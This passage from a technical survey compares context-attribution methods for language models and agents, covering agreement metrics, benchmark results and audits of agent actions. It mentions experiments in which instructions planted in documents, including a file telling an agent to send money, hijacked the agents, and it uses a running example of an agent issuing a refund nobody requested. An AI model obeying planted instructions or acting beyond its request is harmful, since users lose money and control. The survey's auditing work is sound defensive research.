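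## Measuring agreement, and results on question answering and summarisation

Two methods can agree completely and both be wrong. In the refund example, leave-one-out and gradient times input are wrong in the same way about the memory note (M) and the agent's thought (T). Researchers therefore use both agreement measures, which compare the rankings of two methods, and faithfulness measures, which compare one method's scores with the effects of changing the context.

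### Comparing two rankings

The simplest agreement measure is how often two methods give their top score to the same segment. If one of them picked at random from n segments, they would match in 1/n of cases. Top-k overlap is the share of one method's k highest-scored segments that also appear in the other method's top k. By chance, it averages k/n.

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings in full. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. The correlation between unrelated rankings of n items has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), so in a short context it can be large by chance.

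The table applies these formulas to the refund example and to the average number of sentences in three of the datasets that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used. CNN DailyMail contains news articles to summarise, and TyDi QA contains questions about whole Wikipedia articles.

| Context | Segments | Same top segment by chance | Top-5 overlap by chance | Standard deviation of chance rank correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
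| Refund example | 5 | 20% | 100% | 0.50 |
| CNN DailyMail | 32.4 | 3% | 15% | 0.18 |
| HotpotQA | 42.0 | 2% | 12% | 0.16 |
| TyDi QA | 165.8 | 0.6% | 3% | 0.08 |

A top-5 overlap of 30% would be weak evidence of agreement on a news article and strong evidence on a long Wikipedia page.

Leave-one-out and the linear surrogate both work by ablation, yet they disagree about the refund. Tied segments share the average of the ranks they occupy:

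| Segment | Leave-one-out score | Rank | Surrogate weight | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User message (U) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Memory note (M) | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Thought (T) | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Shipping record (R) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Policy (P) | −1 | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The rank correlation is 0.46, which is within one standard deviation of chance for five segments. The positive correlation comes entirely from the policy, which both methods rank last. Among the other four segments, the correlation is −0.27. The surrogate's top two segments are M and T, while leave-one-out ranks U first and has a three-way tie for second. Breaking that tie at random gives an average top-2 overlap of 33%, slightly below the 40% expected by chance.

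The two methods disagree because they measure the effects of different removals, so neither result is a measurement error. An auditor who finds this disagreement in a real transcript should suspect that M and T are redundant and try removing them together.

Rank correlations also depend on how the analyst treats negative scores. The invented attention scores used earlier, which have no sign, have a rank correlation of −0.67 with the leave-one-out scores. If the analyst ranks the leave-one-out scores by absolute value instead, the correlation is 0.29.

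Another weakness is that rank correlation counts the order of negligible segments as much as the order of important ones. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, the top sentence behind part of a news summary has a surrogate weight of 34.3. In another, a question about which party an Australian politician represented, the top sentence has a weight of 0.04. The model may have been able to answer without the article, or the article may have implied the answer in several places. In either case, no single sentence had much effect, so the order of the sentences hardly matters.

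### Comparing scores with measured effects

Top-k drop removes the k highest-scored segments together and measures how much less likely the recorded action becomes:

top-k drop = log p(action | context) − log p(action | context without the top k)

A larger drop means the method found segments with more joint influence. Removing random segments usually causes some drop too, and its size differs between contexts, so the fairest baseline is the average drop from removing k random segments of the same context.

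The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests how well a method's scores predict the effect of removing different sets of segments. The analyst removes many random sets, one at a time. For each, the analyst adds up the scores of the remaining segments and has the model compute the probability of the recorded action. LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the probabilities. Its chance value is zero. Because LDS uses only ranks, it is the same whether the analyst uses probability, log-probability or log-odds.

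For the refund example, it is possible to calculate both measures exactly:

| Measure | Leave-one-out | Surrogate | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 drop | 0.19 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Top-2 drop | 0.19 | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| LDS over all 32 contexts | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0 |

The surrogate does worse than chance on top-1 drop, because removing M alone has no effect, but far better than leave-one-out on top-2 drop. Leave-one-out does worse on top-2 drop than a random pair of segments, because one in ten random pairs consists of M and T. On log-odds, leave-one-out would score 1 and the random pair 0.5, so the choice of scale can reverse a comparison.

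Leave-one-out's LDS of 0.59 is surprisingly high for a method that gives zero to both segments behind the refund. Three-quarters of the contexts contain M or T or both, and among these the user message and the policy determine their order. A method scores higher on LDS for getting that order right, even though the effects are small. A high LDS therefore doesn't show that a method found the main driver.

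When researchers know the cause in advance, they can use Hit@1, the share of cases in which the top-scored segment is one annotators marked as the cause. If one of n segments is marked, random scoring would give an expected Hit@1 of 1/n. Hit@1 doesn't require deleting segments, but the labels must be correct.

### The built-in advantage of ablation methods

Top-k drop and LDS both evaluate scores by deleting text, which favours methods that also compute their scores by deleting text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call leave-one-out an oracle for top-1 drop. It ranks segments by the quantity that top-1 drop measures, so no other method can beat it. This guarantee doesn't hold for k above 1, as the refund example shows.

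The surrogate has a similar advantage on LDS. LASSO fits its weights to the results of random removals, and LDS measures how well those weights predict the results of other random removals. The test removals are new, so a surrogate that merely memorised its training data would do badly. But they come from the same distribution as the 32 or more removals used to fit the surrogate, whereas attention and gradient methods use only the full context.

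AT2, which learns a coefficient for each attention head, has a training objective even closer to the test metric. Training maximises the correlation between the predicted and measured results of randomly removing parts of the context, and LDS is the rank version of that correlation.

A good reply to this objection starts from the definition of influence in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, where a set of tokens influenced the output if removing them would substantially change it. On that definition, deletion measures influence directly, while attention and gradients are attempts to estimate it with less computation, so deletion's advantage is not unfair. The shop's question about the refund is also at least partly about removal, since the shop may want to delete the memory note.

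The reply justifies judging attention and gradients by deletion, but it doesn't settle whether leave-one-out or the surrogate is better, because that depends on which deletions are used. The problem of unnatural inputs also remains. A surrogate fitted to damaged contexts learns to predict the effects of the damage too. This raises its LDS, but its scores may not be accurate for a carefully edited context.

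The kind of intervention can also change which method does best. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* recounts that Serrano and Smith tested attention in 2019 by setting attention weights to zero instead of removing text. The size of a weight partly predicted the effect of zeroing it, but gradients predicted it better.

### ContextCite against the other methods

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons for ContextCite, their sparse linear surrogate. They used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini to generate responses for up to 1,000 random examples from each of CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA and TyDi QA. They split each response into sentences, scored the context for each sentence separately, and averaged the top-1, top-3 and top-5 drops and the LDS. The baselines were leave-one-out, average attention, the gradient norm, and sentence-embedding similarity, which compares each source's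 meaning with the response's without using the model that wrote the response.

With only 32 removals, the surrogate matched or beat every baseline on both measures, and more removals, up to 256, improved it further. Leave-one-out needs one removal per sentence, or about 166 for an average TyDi QA context, so the surrogate did at least as well there with about a fifth of the removals. This comparison is the most convincing part of the result, because both methods work by deletion, as does the test.

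Attention was much less consistent. It came close to the surrogate on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, even though the score definition, datasets and tests were the same. An analyst who had checked attention only on Llama could reasonably have trusted it on Phi too, and would have been wrong.

An appendix adds a third model, Mistral-7B, and another question-answering dataset, MS MARCO, in which the questions are real searches. It also adds three baselines:

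- attention rollout
- a gradient norm that squares the entries of the gradient before adding them up
- gradient times input

The surrogate again performed best for every model and dataset. Average attention was the best of the attention scores, so tracing the weights through the layers did not help.

Gradient times input did worse than the gradient norm, although only gradient times input estimates the effect of removing text. This is probably because the gradient at the full text poorly predicts the effect of removing a whole sentence.

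Llama-3-70B gave the same ranking of methods in a smaller test on CNN DailyMail and HotpotQA, with 32 removals and fewer baselines. On the reading-comprehension dataset DROP, where the segments were single words instead of sentences, the surrogate still matched or beat the baselines but had a lower LDS. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a statement depends on more segments when the segments are words, which makes the weights less sparse, and because words interact more strongly than sentences. An agent's tool call may well be more like the word-level case if the analyst scores individual arguments and fields.

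The paper presents these results in charts, without tables of values, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

### Learned attention weights against averaged ones

Poor results for average attention could mean that attention weights contain little information about influence, or that averaging discards that information. AT2 helps distinguish these explanations because it uses the same weights and changes only how much each head counts.

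*Learning to Attribute with Attention* tested AT2 on 400 examples each from CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, MS MARCO and Natural Questions, which pairs Google searches with Wikipedia articles. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The paper used top-5 drop and LDS to score attributions to both sentences and single tokens. AT2 consistently beat average attention and the gradient norm, and performed about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each example using 32 to 256 removals.

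It did so even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did badly, so that model's attention weights did contain useful information that averaging lost. Averaging may do less harm in Llama because AT2's largest coefficients are spread more evenly over Llama's layers, but two model families are too few to establish a pattern.

The test most similar to an agent setting used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. The segments were pieces of that reasoning and of any supplied text. The tasks were DROP and survey questions about global issues, and AT2 again outperformed average attention and the gradient norm. This result is more relevant to agents than the ones on news articles, because an agent's context also includes reasoning. However, the test removed pieces from finished reasoning and did not let the model reason again without them.

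### How well other methods reproduce leave-one-out

AttriBoT's evaluation is narrower. Liu and colleagues wanted a fast approximation to the leave-one-out scores of large models, so they judged every method by how well it agreed with those scores.

They first computed exact leave-one-out scores with Llama 3.1 70B and used a statistical outlier test to pick out the segments with unusually high scores. They then measured the average precision of each method's ranking. This is the mean of the shares found by calculating, at each outlier, what fraction of the segments up to and including that outlier are outliers. If a method ranks a context's two outliers first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. For a single outlier among 42 segments, a random ranking would average about 0.10.

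Looking only at outliers avoids the problem of ranking negligible segments. But the test then can't detect redundancy, because a segment with a copy elsewhere has a low leave-one-out score and is never an outlier. In the refund example, the test would penalise a method for correctly ranking M and T first.

The comparison covered about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 (questions about Wikipedia articles) and QASPER (questions about research papers). The baselines were total attention, the gradient norm, embedding similarity and ContextCite. None of them beat AttriBoT on both speed and accuracy. ContextCite matched AttriBoT at recovering the outliers only with orders of magnitude more computing time.

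ContextCite's weaker result here is consistent with its success on LDS, because its weights estimate average effects over contexts with about half the content removed, while this test measures the effect of single removals from full contexts. In each of the three papers, the paper's own method did best on a measure close to what that method computes. Each group chose a measure to fit its goal, so the results can't be combined into a single ranking.

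Liu and colleagues also had smaller models score the 70B model's answers. On sentences from HotpotQA, their scores correlated with the 70B model's leave-one-out scores at 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion. Even the smaller models recovered the outliers better than many baselines that took far more computing time. For this purpose, the choice of method seems to matter more than the choice of model, at least within one family.

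Those correlations compare scores, not ranks, so a few large scores can account for most of the agreement. The 8B model's ten highest-scored segments contained 85% of the large model's outliers. An auditor who read only those ten would miss about one important segment in seven.

HotpotQA also marks the sentences that a person would need to answer each question. Liu and colleagues found that their approximations matched these human labels more closely than they matched the 70B model's own scores. Making the computation 300 times faster reduced average precision on the labels by only 10%. But the labels show which sentences support the answer, and the model may have used different ones. Agreement with the labels is therefore useful in a citation tool but is weaker evidence of which sentences influenced the model.

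### Tests that don't rely on deletion

Planting a cause in the text gives a reference answer that doesn't come from any attribution method. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted malicious instructions into documents, kept the cases where the instructions worked, and checked whether ContextCite scored the planted text highest.

| Model | Attack | Planted text ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
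| Phi-3-mini | Written by hand | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | Found by automated search | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | Found by automated search | 98.8% | 100% |

The documents had many sentences, so these rates are far above chance. The two sets for Phi-3-mini contained only about 20 cases each, so the difference between 85% and 90% is meaningless. The planted text in a successful attack is also easy to find, because it usually has one large effect and no duplicate.

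One of the misses shows why labels need checking. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted an attack meant to cause a refusal into a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, a town in New York, and Phi-3-mini refused to summarise it. ContextCite gave its top score to a different sentence, about a protester who set himself on fire. The researchers then found that the model refused to discuss the article even without the attack, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause.

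The other attribution methods did not take this test, though Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison when they evaluated TracLLM.

Another approach is to have the model answer again using only the passages that a method picks as most important. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* did this for each method on 4,000 HotpotQA questions and compared the new answers with the correct ones. The passages picked by AT2 improved the answers more than those picked by average attention or by a surrogate with 32 removals.

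Unlike top-k drop, this test allows the output to change, but it rewards correct answers rather than accurate predictions of what the model will write. A method could do well by selecting relevant passages that the model ignored the first time. In the shop example, a method could similarly do well by making the agent behave better, without identifying what made it issue the refund.

### Direct correlations in recent models

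Published correlations between attention, gradients and ablation are easy to find for small classifiers. Jain and Wallace measured them in 2019, and You and colleagues measured them for BERT in 2025. Such measurements seem to be scarcer for recent language models, and the available results need careful reading.

*Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025), which concerns errors in models' written reasoning, compares attention scores with saliency scores for correct and incorrect answers. It reports that they behave very similarly and concludes that attention can stand in for saliency. But it defines saliency as the attention weight multiplied by its gradient, so part of the similarity follows from the definition. Even if the gradient sizes were unrelated to the attention weights, and the logarithms of both had equal variance, the logarithm of saliency would have a correlation of 0.71 with the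 logarithm of attention. The result may justify using attention to approximate this saliency score, but it isn't independent evidence that attention and gradients agree.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) plots integrated-gradients scores against the measured effects of ablation for two recent models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In ten random examples, the correlation was lower when the comparison included every token. The paper suggests this is because most tokens have low scores, so noise has more influence on the result.

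If that is right, a single correlation can overstate or understate agreement. It may be high when only high-scored tokens are compared, because this leaves out the tokens on which the methods disagree. It may be low when all tokens are compared, because of differences too small to matter. Reporting the overlap among the top few segments as well as the correlation would help show which has happened.

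Liaw and colleagues offer a mathematical account of when a gradient should agree with leave-one-out. They let the strength of each token vary continuously from fully present to fully masked, and write the score after a removal as a series:

score without s = score with everything + slope term + second-order term + third-order term + …

The gradient with respect to the masking strength gives the slope term exactly, and its disagreement with leave-one-out is the sum of all the later terms. The gradient approximates the effect of removing the token well when those terms are small, but can badly underestimate it when they are large.

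Their method relies on a condition called stability, which requires the later terms to shrink faster than any fixed ratio as the order rises. They report that Llama-3.2-1B behaved consistently with this on a small retrieval task. Their algorithm still estimates the later terms from random probes instead of relying on the slope alone, and it tests the most uncertain tokens by removing them.

Gradients do better here than in the ContextCite and AT2 comparisons, but this is a different kind of gradient. Liaw and colleagues vary how strongly the model can attend to a token, while the usual baselines vary the numbers in the token's embedding. The account also covers only agreement with leave-one-out, so it doesn't help with redundant segments such as M and T.

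## How the methods compare with labelled causes of agent actions

There is less evidence about agent actions than about question answering. Three studies from 2026 compared attribution scores with labels marking the segments that people or language models judged to be the basis of a recorded action. Together, the studies tested leave-one-out, prefix gain, Drop and Hold, ContextCite and gradients, but none tested attention.

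### Where the labels came from

Qian and colleagues had the smallest set, with eight runs of an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They designed seven of the scenarios themselves and took the eighth from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The agent behaved well in four runs and in the other four did something undesirable that no error message would reveal. Five people independently marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to the final action, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. Qian and colleagues computed the attribution scores with the same model that the agent used.

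Chen and colleagues labelled one primary cause for each of 1,351 runs from three sources. AgentDojo tests tool-using agents on data that may contain planted instructions. The other two sources, Stage and Canary, belong to a security benchmark called Agent3Sigma. Stage consists of multi-turn conversations, and Canary gives agents real tools in a working computer environment. A program checked the form of each label, a language model checked its meaning, and labels that failed went back to a language model for repair. Chen and colleagues mention human review in their introduction, but they don't include it in their account of the procedure or report a rate of agreement with people. They also don't name the model that computed the attribution scores.

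Liu and colleagues proposed the contrastive gradient method built from an auditor's question. They collected 1,396 such questions about runs from AgentDojo and τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service. The questions ask which policy applied, where an argument's value came from, how an earlier failure led to the action, or what caused an unsafe action. GPT-5.6 drafted the labels and people reviewed them. Each question has one labelled source, usually followed by several segments of intermediate evidence, which carry the information from the source to the action. The median context has 23 steps, and the source is typically five steps before the action. The main comparisons use 1,041 questions about actions by GPT-4.1, and three small proxy models compute the scores.

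### Sentences within an important message

Qian and colleagues scored sentences only inside messages selected by prefix gain, so their results don't test whether prefix gain found the right message. Hit@3 counts a success if any marked sentence ranks in the top three, and Hit@5 if any ranks in the top five.

| Method | Hit@1 | Hit@3 | Hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop and Hold | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
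| Leave-one-out | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| ContextCite | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Before rounding, the Hit@1 figures are 0.9375 and 0.8125, or 15/16 and 13/16, which is consistent with a test on 16 messages, two from each run. If so, Drop and Hold succeeded on only two more messages than the other methods. If the methods were equally good and differed on only two messages, Drop and Hold would do better on both a quarter of the time.

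The Hit@5 scores are also less impressive than they look. In a message of ten sentences with two marked, five random picks would include at least one marked sentence 78% of the time. The study has no random baseline, so it's hard to tell how much better than chance any of these methods did.

The study also tested a gradient score, but some of the longer cases ran out of memory, and the reported figures cover only the cases that finished. The paper gives Hit@3 and Hit@5 as 1.00 and Hit@1 as 0.0230. The Hit@1 figure is probably a misprint, because an average of yes-or-no results can round to 0.0230 only if there are at least 87 of them, and eight runs are likely to have produced far fewer. The study therefore can't show how often gradients rank a marked sentence first.

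In one run, the agent is a family financial assistant told to favour extreme frugality. The user reports that an expensive gaming laptop unexpectedly saved money and brought in extra income, then asks about a $1,000 ergonomic chair. The agent recommends the chair. The user's report about the laptop had a high prefix gain, and its top sentence was the one about the laptop's performance helping the user earn $800. The agent's later response, in which it recalled the laptop while weighing up the chair, also scored highly.

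This closely resembles the refund example, with the laptop report in place of the memory note (M) and the agent's recollection in place of its thought (T). The explanation is convincing, but Qian and colleagues didn't delete the report and run the agent again. Their evidence is the scores and how well the story fits.

### Prefix gain against leave-one-out

Chen and colleagues compared prefix gain and leave-one-out on whole segments. They divided the actions into three types. A task-aligned action advances what the user asked for, an unsafe action is harmful or serves an attacker, and a safety refusal declines a request. The table gives Hit@1 for the 1,349 runs they scored:

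| Type of action | Benchmark | Runs | Prefix gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aligned | AgentDojo | 409 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Unsafe | AgentDojo | 231 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Unsafe | Stage | 186 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Unsafe | Canary | 114 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Safety refusal | Stage | 308 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Safety refusal | Canary | 101 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| All | | 1,349 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

Leave-one-out did better overall, but the order reverses for task-aligned actions and, narrowly, for unsafe actions on Canary. Much of this pattern depends on how far the labelled cause was from the action:

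| Type of action | Position of labelled cause | Runs | Prefix gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aligned | Just before the action | 117 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Task-aligned | Further back | 292 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Unsafe | Just before the action | 189 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Unsafe | Further back | 342 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Safety refusal | Just before the action | 205 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Safety refusal | Further back | 204 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

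The perfect scores in the first row mean little, because those contexts usually contained only a system message and the user's request. In the other task-aligned runs, leave-one-out found the labelled cause only 12% of the time. This is probably because, once an agent has made a few tool calls, the calls and their results largely reveal the request, so removing it changes little. Prefix gain attributes the action to the request because the request came first.

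For unsafe actions, about four-fifths of leave-one-out's lead comes from runs in which the cause was the segment just before the action. When the cause was earlier, the two methods performed fairly similarly.

These counts also provide a baseline that Chen and colleagues don't report. Always choosing the segment just before the action, without using the model, would score 0.29 on task-aligned actions, 0.36 on unsafe actions, 0.50 on refusals and 0.38 overall. Prefix gain scores 0.37 overall. Leave-one-out beats the baseline on all three types, though only modestly on task-aligned actions, where always choosing the user's request would probably do well.

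When prefix gain didn't rank the labelled cause of a refusal first, it usually ranked it close to first. A segment's reciprocal rank is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages this over all cases. For the refusals where prefix gain didn't rank the cause first, the average reciprocal rank was 0.41, which suggests that the cause was often second.

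Liu and colleagues found a more extreme version of the same pattern. With the proxy model Granite 3.3-2B, prefix gain ranked the labelled source first for only one of 1,041 questions, but put it in the top three for 42% of them. The segment ranked first instead was most likely an opening message, which can get a large gain just because the call makes sense once that message is added. If so, comparing each gain with the gain for a different plausible action might remove much of the problem.

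For some unsafe actions, Chen and colleagues also labelled segments other than the primary cause. An attack chain contains the steps that spread the attacker's influence, and an execution chain contains the steps the agent took to carry out the harmful action. Leave-one-out was better than prefix gain at finding execution chains on all three benchmarks. Its top three segments contained 64% to 90% of the labelled steps, compared with 26% to 66% for prefix gain.

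Prefix gain found 47% of the steps in attack chains on Stage, against 21% for leave-one-out. It also led on Canary, though only 12 Canary runs had an attack chain. On AgentDojo it found none of the steps, while leave-one-out found 23%. An auditor who wants to know how an attack developed over a conversation may need prefix gain, even though leave-one-out is better at finding the single labelled cause of most unsafe actions.

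### Gradients and ContextCite on audit questions

Liu and colleagues compared more methods, and their tests are the only ones of the three with usable first-place results for gradients. The first table shows how well each method ranked the labelled source, measured by MRR:

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 64 removals | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
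| Prefix gain | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Gradient norm, summed | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| The same, divided by √n | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| With the question's contrast added | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Full method, with word relevance added | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The second table covers the intermediate evidence. Its measure, mean average precision, averages over questions the same precision score that AttriBoT's evaluation used for outliers:

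| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 64 removals | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Prefix gain | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Gradient norm, summed | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| The same, divided by √n | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| With the question's contrast added | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Full method, with word relevance added | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

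The evidence test leaves out all segments before the labelled source, which gives every method part of the answer. The source test is therefore harder and closer to an auditor's task.

The first five rows of each table are the fairest comparison, because none of those methods used the auditor's question. The summed gradient did worse than ContextCite on the source for all three proxies and better on intermediate evidence. Dividing by the square root of a segment's token count, n, made gradients better than ContextCite on the source for Granite and SmolLM, but it made Qwen's result worse. An auditor who tested only one of these models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other two.

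Gradients did much better here than in the tests on question answering, where the surrogate consistently beat the gradient norm. This may be partly because ablation methods have an advantage when the test itself deletes text, which they lose when the test uses labels. Random removals may also have disrupted the agent transcripts more than they disrupted news articles.

The gradient norm's lack of a sign may also have helped. When the label is the policy that applied, the norm can match it even if that policy made the action less likely, but leave-one-out would rank such a policy near the bottom.

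The full method had the highest MRR on the source for every proxy, but its lead on Qwen was tiny, at 0.571 against 0.564 for leave-one-out. It also ranked the source first less often there, in 38% of cases against 45%. Its advantage was clear on the other two proxies. With Granite, it ranked the source first for 57% of questions, against 38% for ContextCite, and with SmolLM it did so for 54%, against 37%.

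The full method also used the auditor's question, which the ablation methods did not have. Liu and colleagues ran those methods in their original form, scoring only the recorded action. That is a reasonable way to test existing methods, but it doesn't show that gradients are better than ablation. The comparison would have been more even if leave-one-out had measured how removing a segment changes the preference between the recorded action and the alternative, or if ContextCite had fitted its surrogate to that preference.

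### One action, several right answers

Whether a score is correct can depend on the auditor's question. Liu and colleagues took 40 runs and changed only the question, keeping the action fixed. The full method's MRR was 0.67 with the original questions and 0.51 when the question merely asked for the source of the action. With a different type of question, which had a different correct source, the MRR was 0.36 measured against the original source and 0.70 measured against the new one.

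A second test used questions about different arguments of the same call. The MRR was 0.52 with the original question, 0.23 when the question no longer named the argument, and 0.18 when it named another one. The method's ranking therefore depends on the question. But the labels from Chen and colleagues allow only one primary cause per action, so some of the errors in their tables could be correct answers to a different question about the same action.

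Liu and colleagues also turned the rankings into a complete system. If all three proxies put the same segment first, the system accepts it. Otherwise, another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, chooses from the segments that at least one proxy ranked in its top three. All three proxies put the same segment first for 38% of questions, and that segment was correct in 77% of those cases.

Overall, the system found the labelled source for 64.5% of questions. The best competitor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the whole transcript and answered directly, and scored 60.4%. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 61.2% to 67.8% and 57.3% to 63.6%. The differences between types of question are much larger:

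| Question | Gradient-based system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy applied? | 86% | 54% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to this? | 42% | 22% |
| Where did this value come from? | 37% | 68% |
| What was behind this unsafe action? | 95% | 99% |

An auditor tracing an order number or address would do better to ask Claude. In 73% of its errors on such questions, Claude chose a later mention of the right value.

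Liu and colleagues' system had weaker results on Who&When, an outside benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, where the task is to find the exact step with the decisive error. The system found that step in 23.8% of runs by automatically generated teams, against 19.1% for random choice, and in 15.5% of runs by hand-built teams, against 4.2% for random choice. The language-model baselines did worse than the system on both sets, and worse than random choice on the runs by automatically generated teams.

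### What agreement with a label measures

A label is a judgement someone made by reading the transcript. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a method can match the label without establishing what caused the action inside the acting model.

The labels are open to disagreement even as readings of the transcript. Two reviewers checked the labelled sources, and at least one of them flagged 246 of the 1,396, or 17.6%. According to the paper, every flag concerned a plausible alternative source, not a clear mistake. The reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the 109 cases they both checked. However, they were judging existing labels, most of which passed, and two reviewers who each flagged 17.6% of cases at random would still agree about 71% of the time.

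The full method stayed ahead on MRR for all three proxies after the flagged cases were removed, so these disagreements probably don't explain its success. More seriously, the labelling rules can pick out something other than what caused the model's action.

In one case, a shopping agent had to fill in a ZIP code. A tool result at step 12 contained the code, the agent used it in a call at step 17, and the action under study used it again at step 18. The label marks step 12 because the code first appeared there, so the gradient-based system's choice of step 17 counted as an error. The transcript doesn't show which copy the model used. Someone checking the accuracy of an address would want the origin, but removing step 12 alone might not have changed the action.

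Labels for failures can differ even more from the effects of removing context. In another example, an agent looks up a customer by email and gets an error. The customer supplies a second address, and the agent tries again. The first lookup is labelled as the source of the second because it started the failed branch, while the customer's message with the new address is labelled only as intermediate evidence. But leave-one-out on the whole call would almost certainly give that message the highest score, because the model couldn't have known the address without it.

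The labelled source of an action may not have made the action more likely. In one annotated example, an airline's policy requires the agent to obtain explicit confirmation before it changes a booking. The customer confirms, the agent cancels the reservation, and the confirmation rule is labelled as the source of the cancellation. Without the rule, the agent would probably have cancelled just as readily, or sooner. A method that measured this correctly would give the rule a score near or below zero, and would be marked down for disagreeing with the label.

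The refund example has the same conflict, because each method can look right or wrong depending on the question behind the label. An annotator looking for the origin of the refund would mark the memory note (M), which prefix gain ranks first and leave-one-out does not. If the auditor asked which policy applied, the annotator would mark the policy (P), which leave-one-out and the linear surrogate both rank last.

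Labels may also favour methods that look for text on the same topic as the question, because a reviewer would naturally look for related wording too. The word-relevance step does this, and it improved the ranking of the labelled source for all three proxies. The improvement helps an auditor find the passage they have in mind, but it is weak evidence that the passage influenced the agent.

People can also overlook text that influenced the model without supporting its answer. In the GAIA run, the agent wrongly answered "Belarus" after a web search returned an article title containing "Belarusian". The method from Qian and colleagues gave that title one of the highest scores, but it also gave fairly high scores to sentences in which the agent wrote that it hadn't found the answer. Those sentences don't support "Belarus", but they could have made the agent more likely to guess. A reader looking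 for evidence for the answer would have had little reason to mark them.

The most trustworthy labels come from attacks that experimenters planted. In one AgentDojo run, a user asks the agent to update an address from a file. The file also contains an instruction to send money to another account, and the agent sends it. The user never mentioned that account, so the transfer would have been very unlikely without the planted text. Cases like this make the comparison on AgentDojo's unsafe actions more informative than most of the others. In that comparison, leave-one-out scored 0.60 and prefix gain scored 0.35.

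## Predicting what an agent does after its context is edited

An edit test changes an agent's context, runs the agent again, and compares the new action with the prediction from the attribution scores. The shop with the unrequested refund needs this test to learn how its agent will behave after an edit. Agreement with labels doesn't show that, and top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score (LDS) only measure how likely the recorded action remains.

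### Choosing again instead of rescoring

Rescoring a recorded refund doesn't show what the agent would do instead. If the shop deletes both the memory note (M) and the agent's thought (T), the refund's probability falls by 0.83, and the combined probability of all other actions rises by the same amount. The agent might send a tracking link, which would solve the problem, or a discount voucher that nobody asked for, which would create a similar one. An analyst can score these alternatives too, but only the ones they think of.

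An agent that runs again may also reason differently, call other tools and receive different results. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) ranks this kind of re-execution as stronger evidence than ContextCite's random removals, which don't establish whether the task's outcome would change. It also points out that the text of a run may not be enough to restore its starting conditions. Some of the state may be hidden, an outside service may have changed, and some actions can't be undone. Edit tests therefore usually need simulated tools that the analyst can reset.

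The agent's randomness also makes an edit's effect harder to judge, because the refund agent would choose something else 12% of the time even with its context unchanged. If the shop deletes the irrelevant shipping record (R) and runs the agent once, it has a 12% chance of seeing the refund disappear and wrongly concluding that the record mattered. The shop should compare the result with repeated runs of the unedited context, not with the single recorded action. Shah includes such a control by resampling a step from the same model without changing anything else.

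Setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable token each time, doesn't fully remove the randomness. Shah notes that hosted models' outputs can still vary because of rounding and the way providers group requests. A local model handling one request at a time, with a fixed random seed, replayed exactly.

### Direct and total effects

A segment's direct effect is its effect on the action when everything later in the transcript stays as recorded. Its total effect also includes any changes that editing the segment causes in the agent's later thoughts, tool calls and results.

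In the refund example, deleting M from the finished transcript leaves the log-odds at 2, because T is still there. Now suppose the shop deletes M and restarts the agent from the point before it wrote T. If the agent never writes T, the log-odds are −3 + 0 + 1 − 1 = −3, a fall of 5. The methods' scores for M are the same in both cases:

| Edit | True fall in log-odds | Leave-one-out | Surrogate | Prefix gain |
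|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete M and keep T | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Delete M and restart before T | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

Leave-one-out gives the direct effect, and prefix gain gives the total effect because it measures M's contribution before T exists. The surrogate's score is wrong by 2.5 in both cases. The surrogate predicts the restart correctly if the analyst realises that T will disappear too and adds the weights for M and T.

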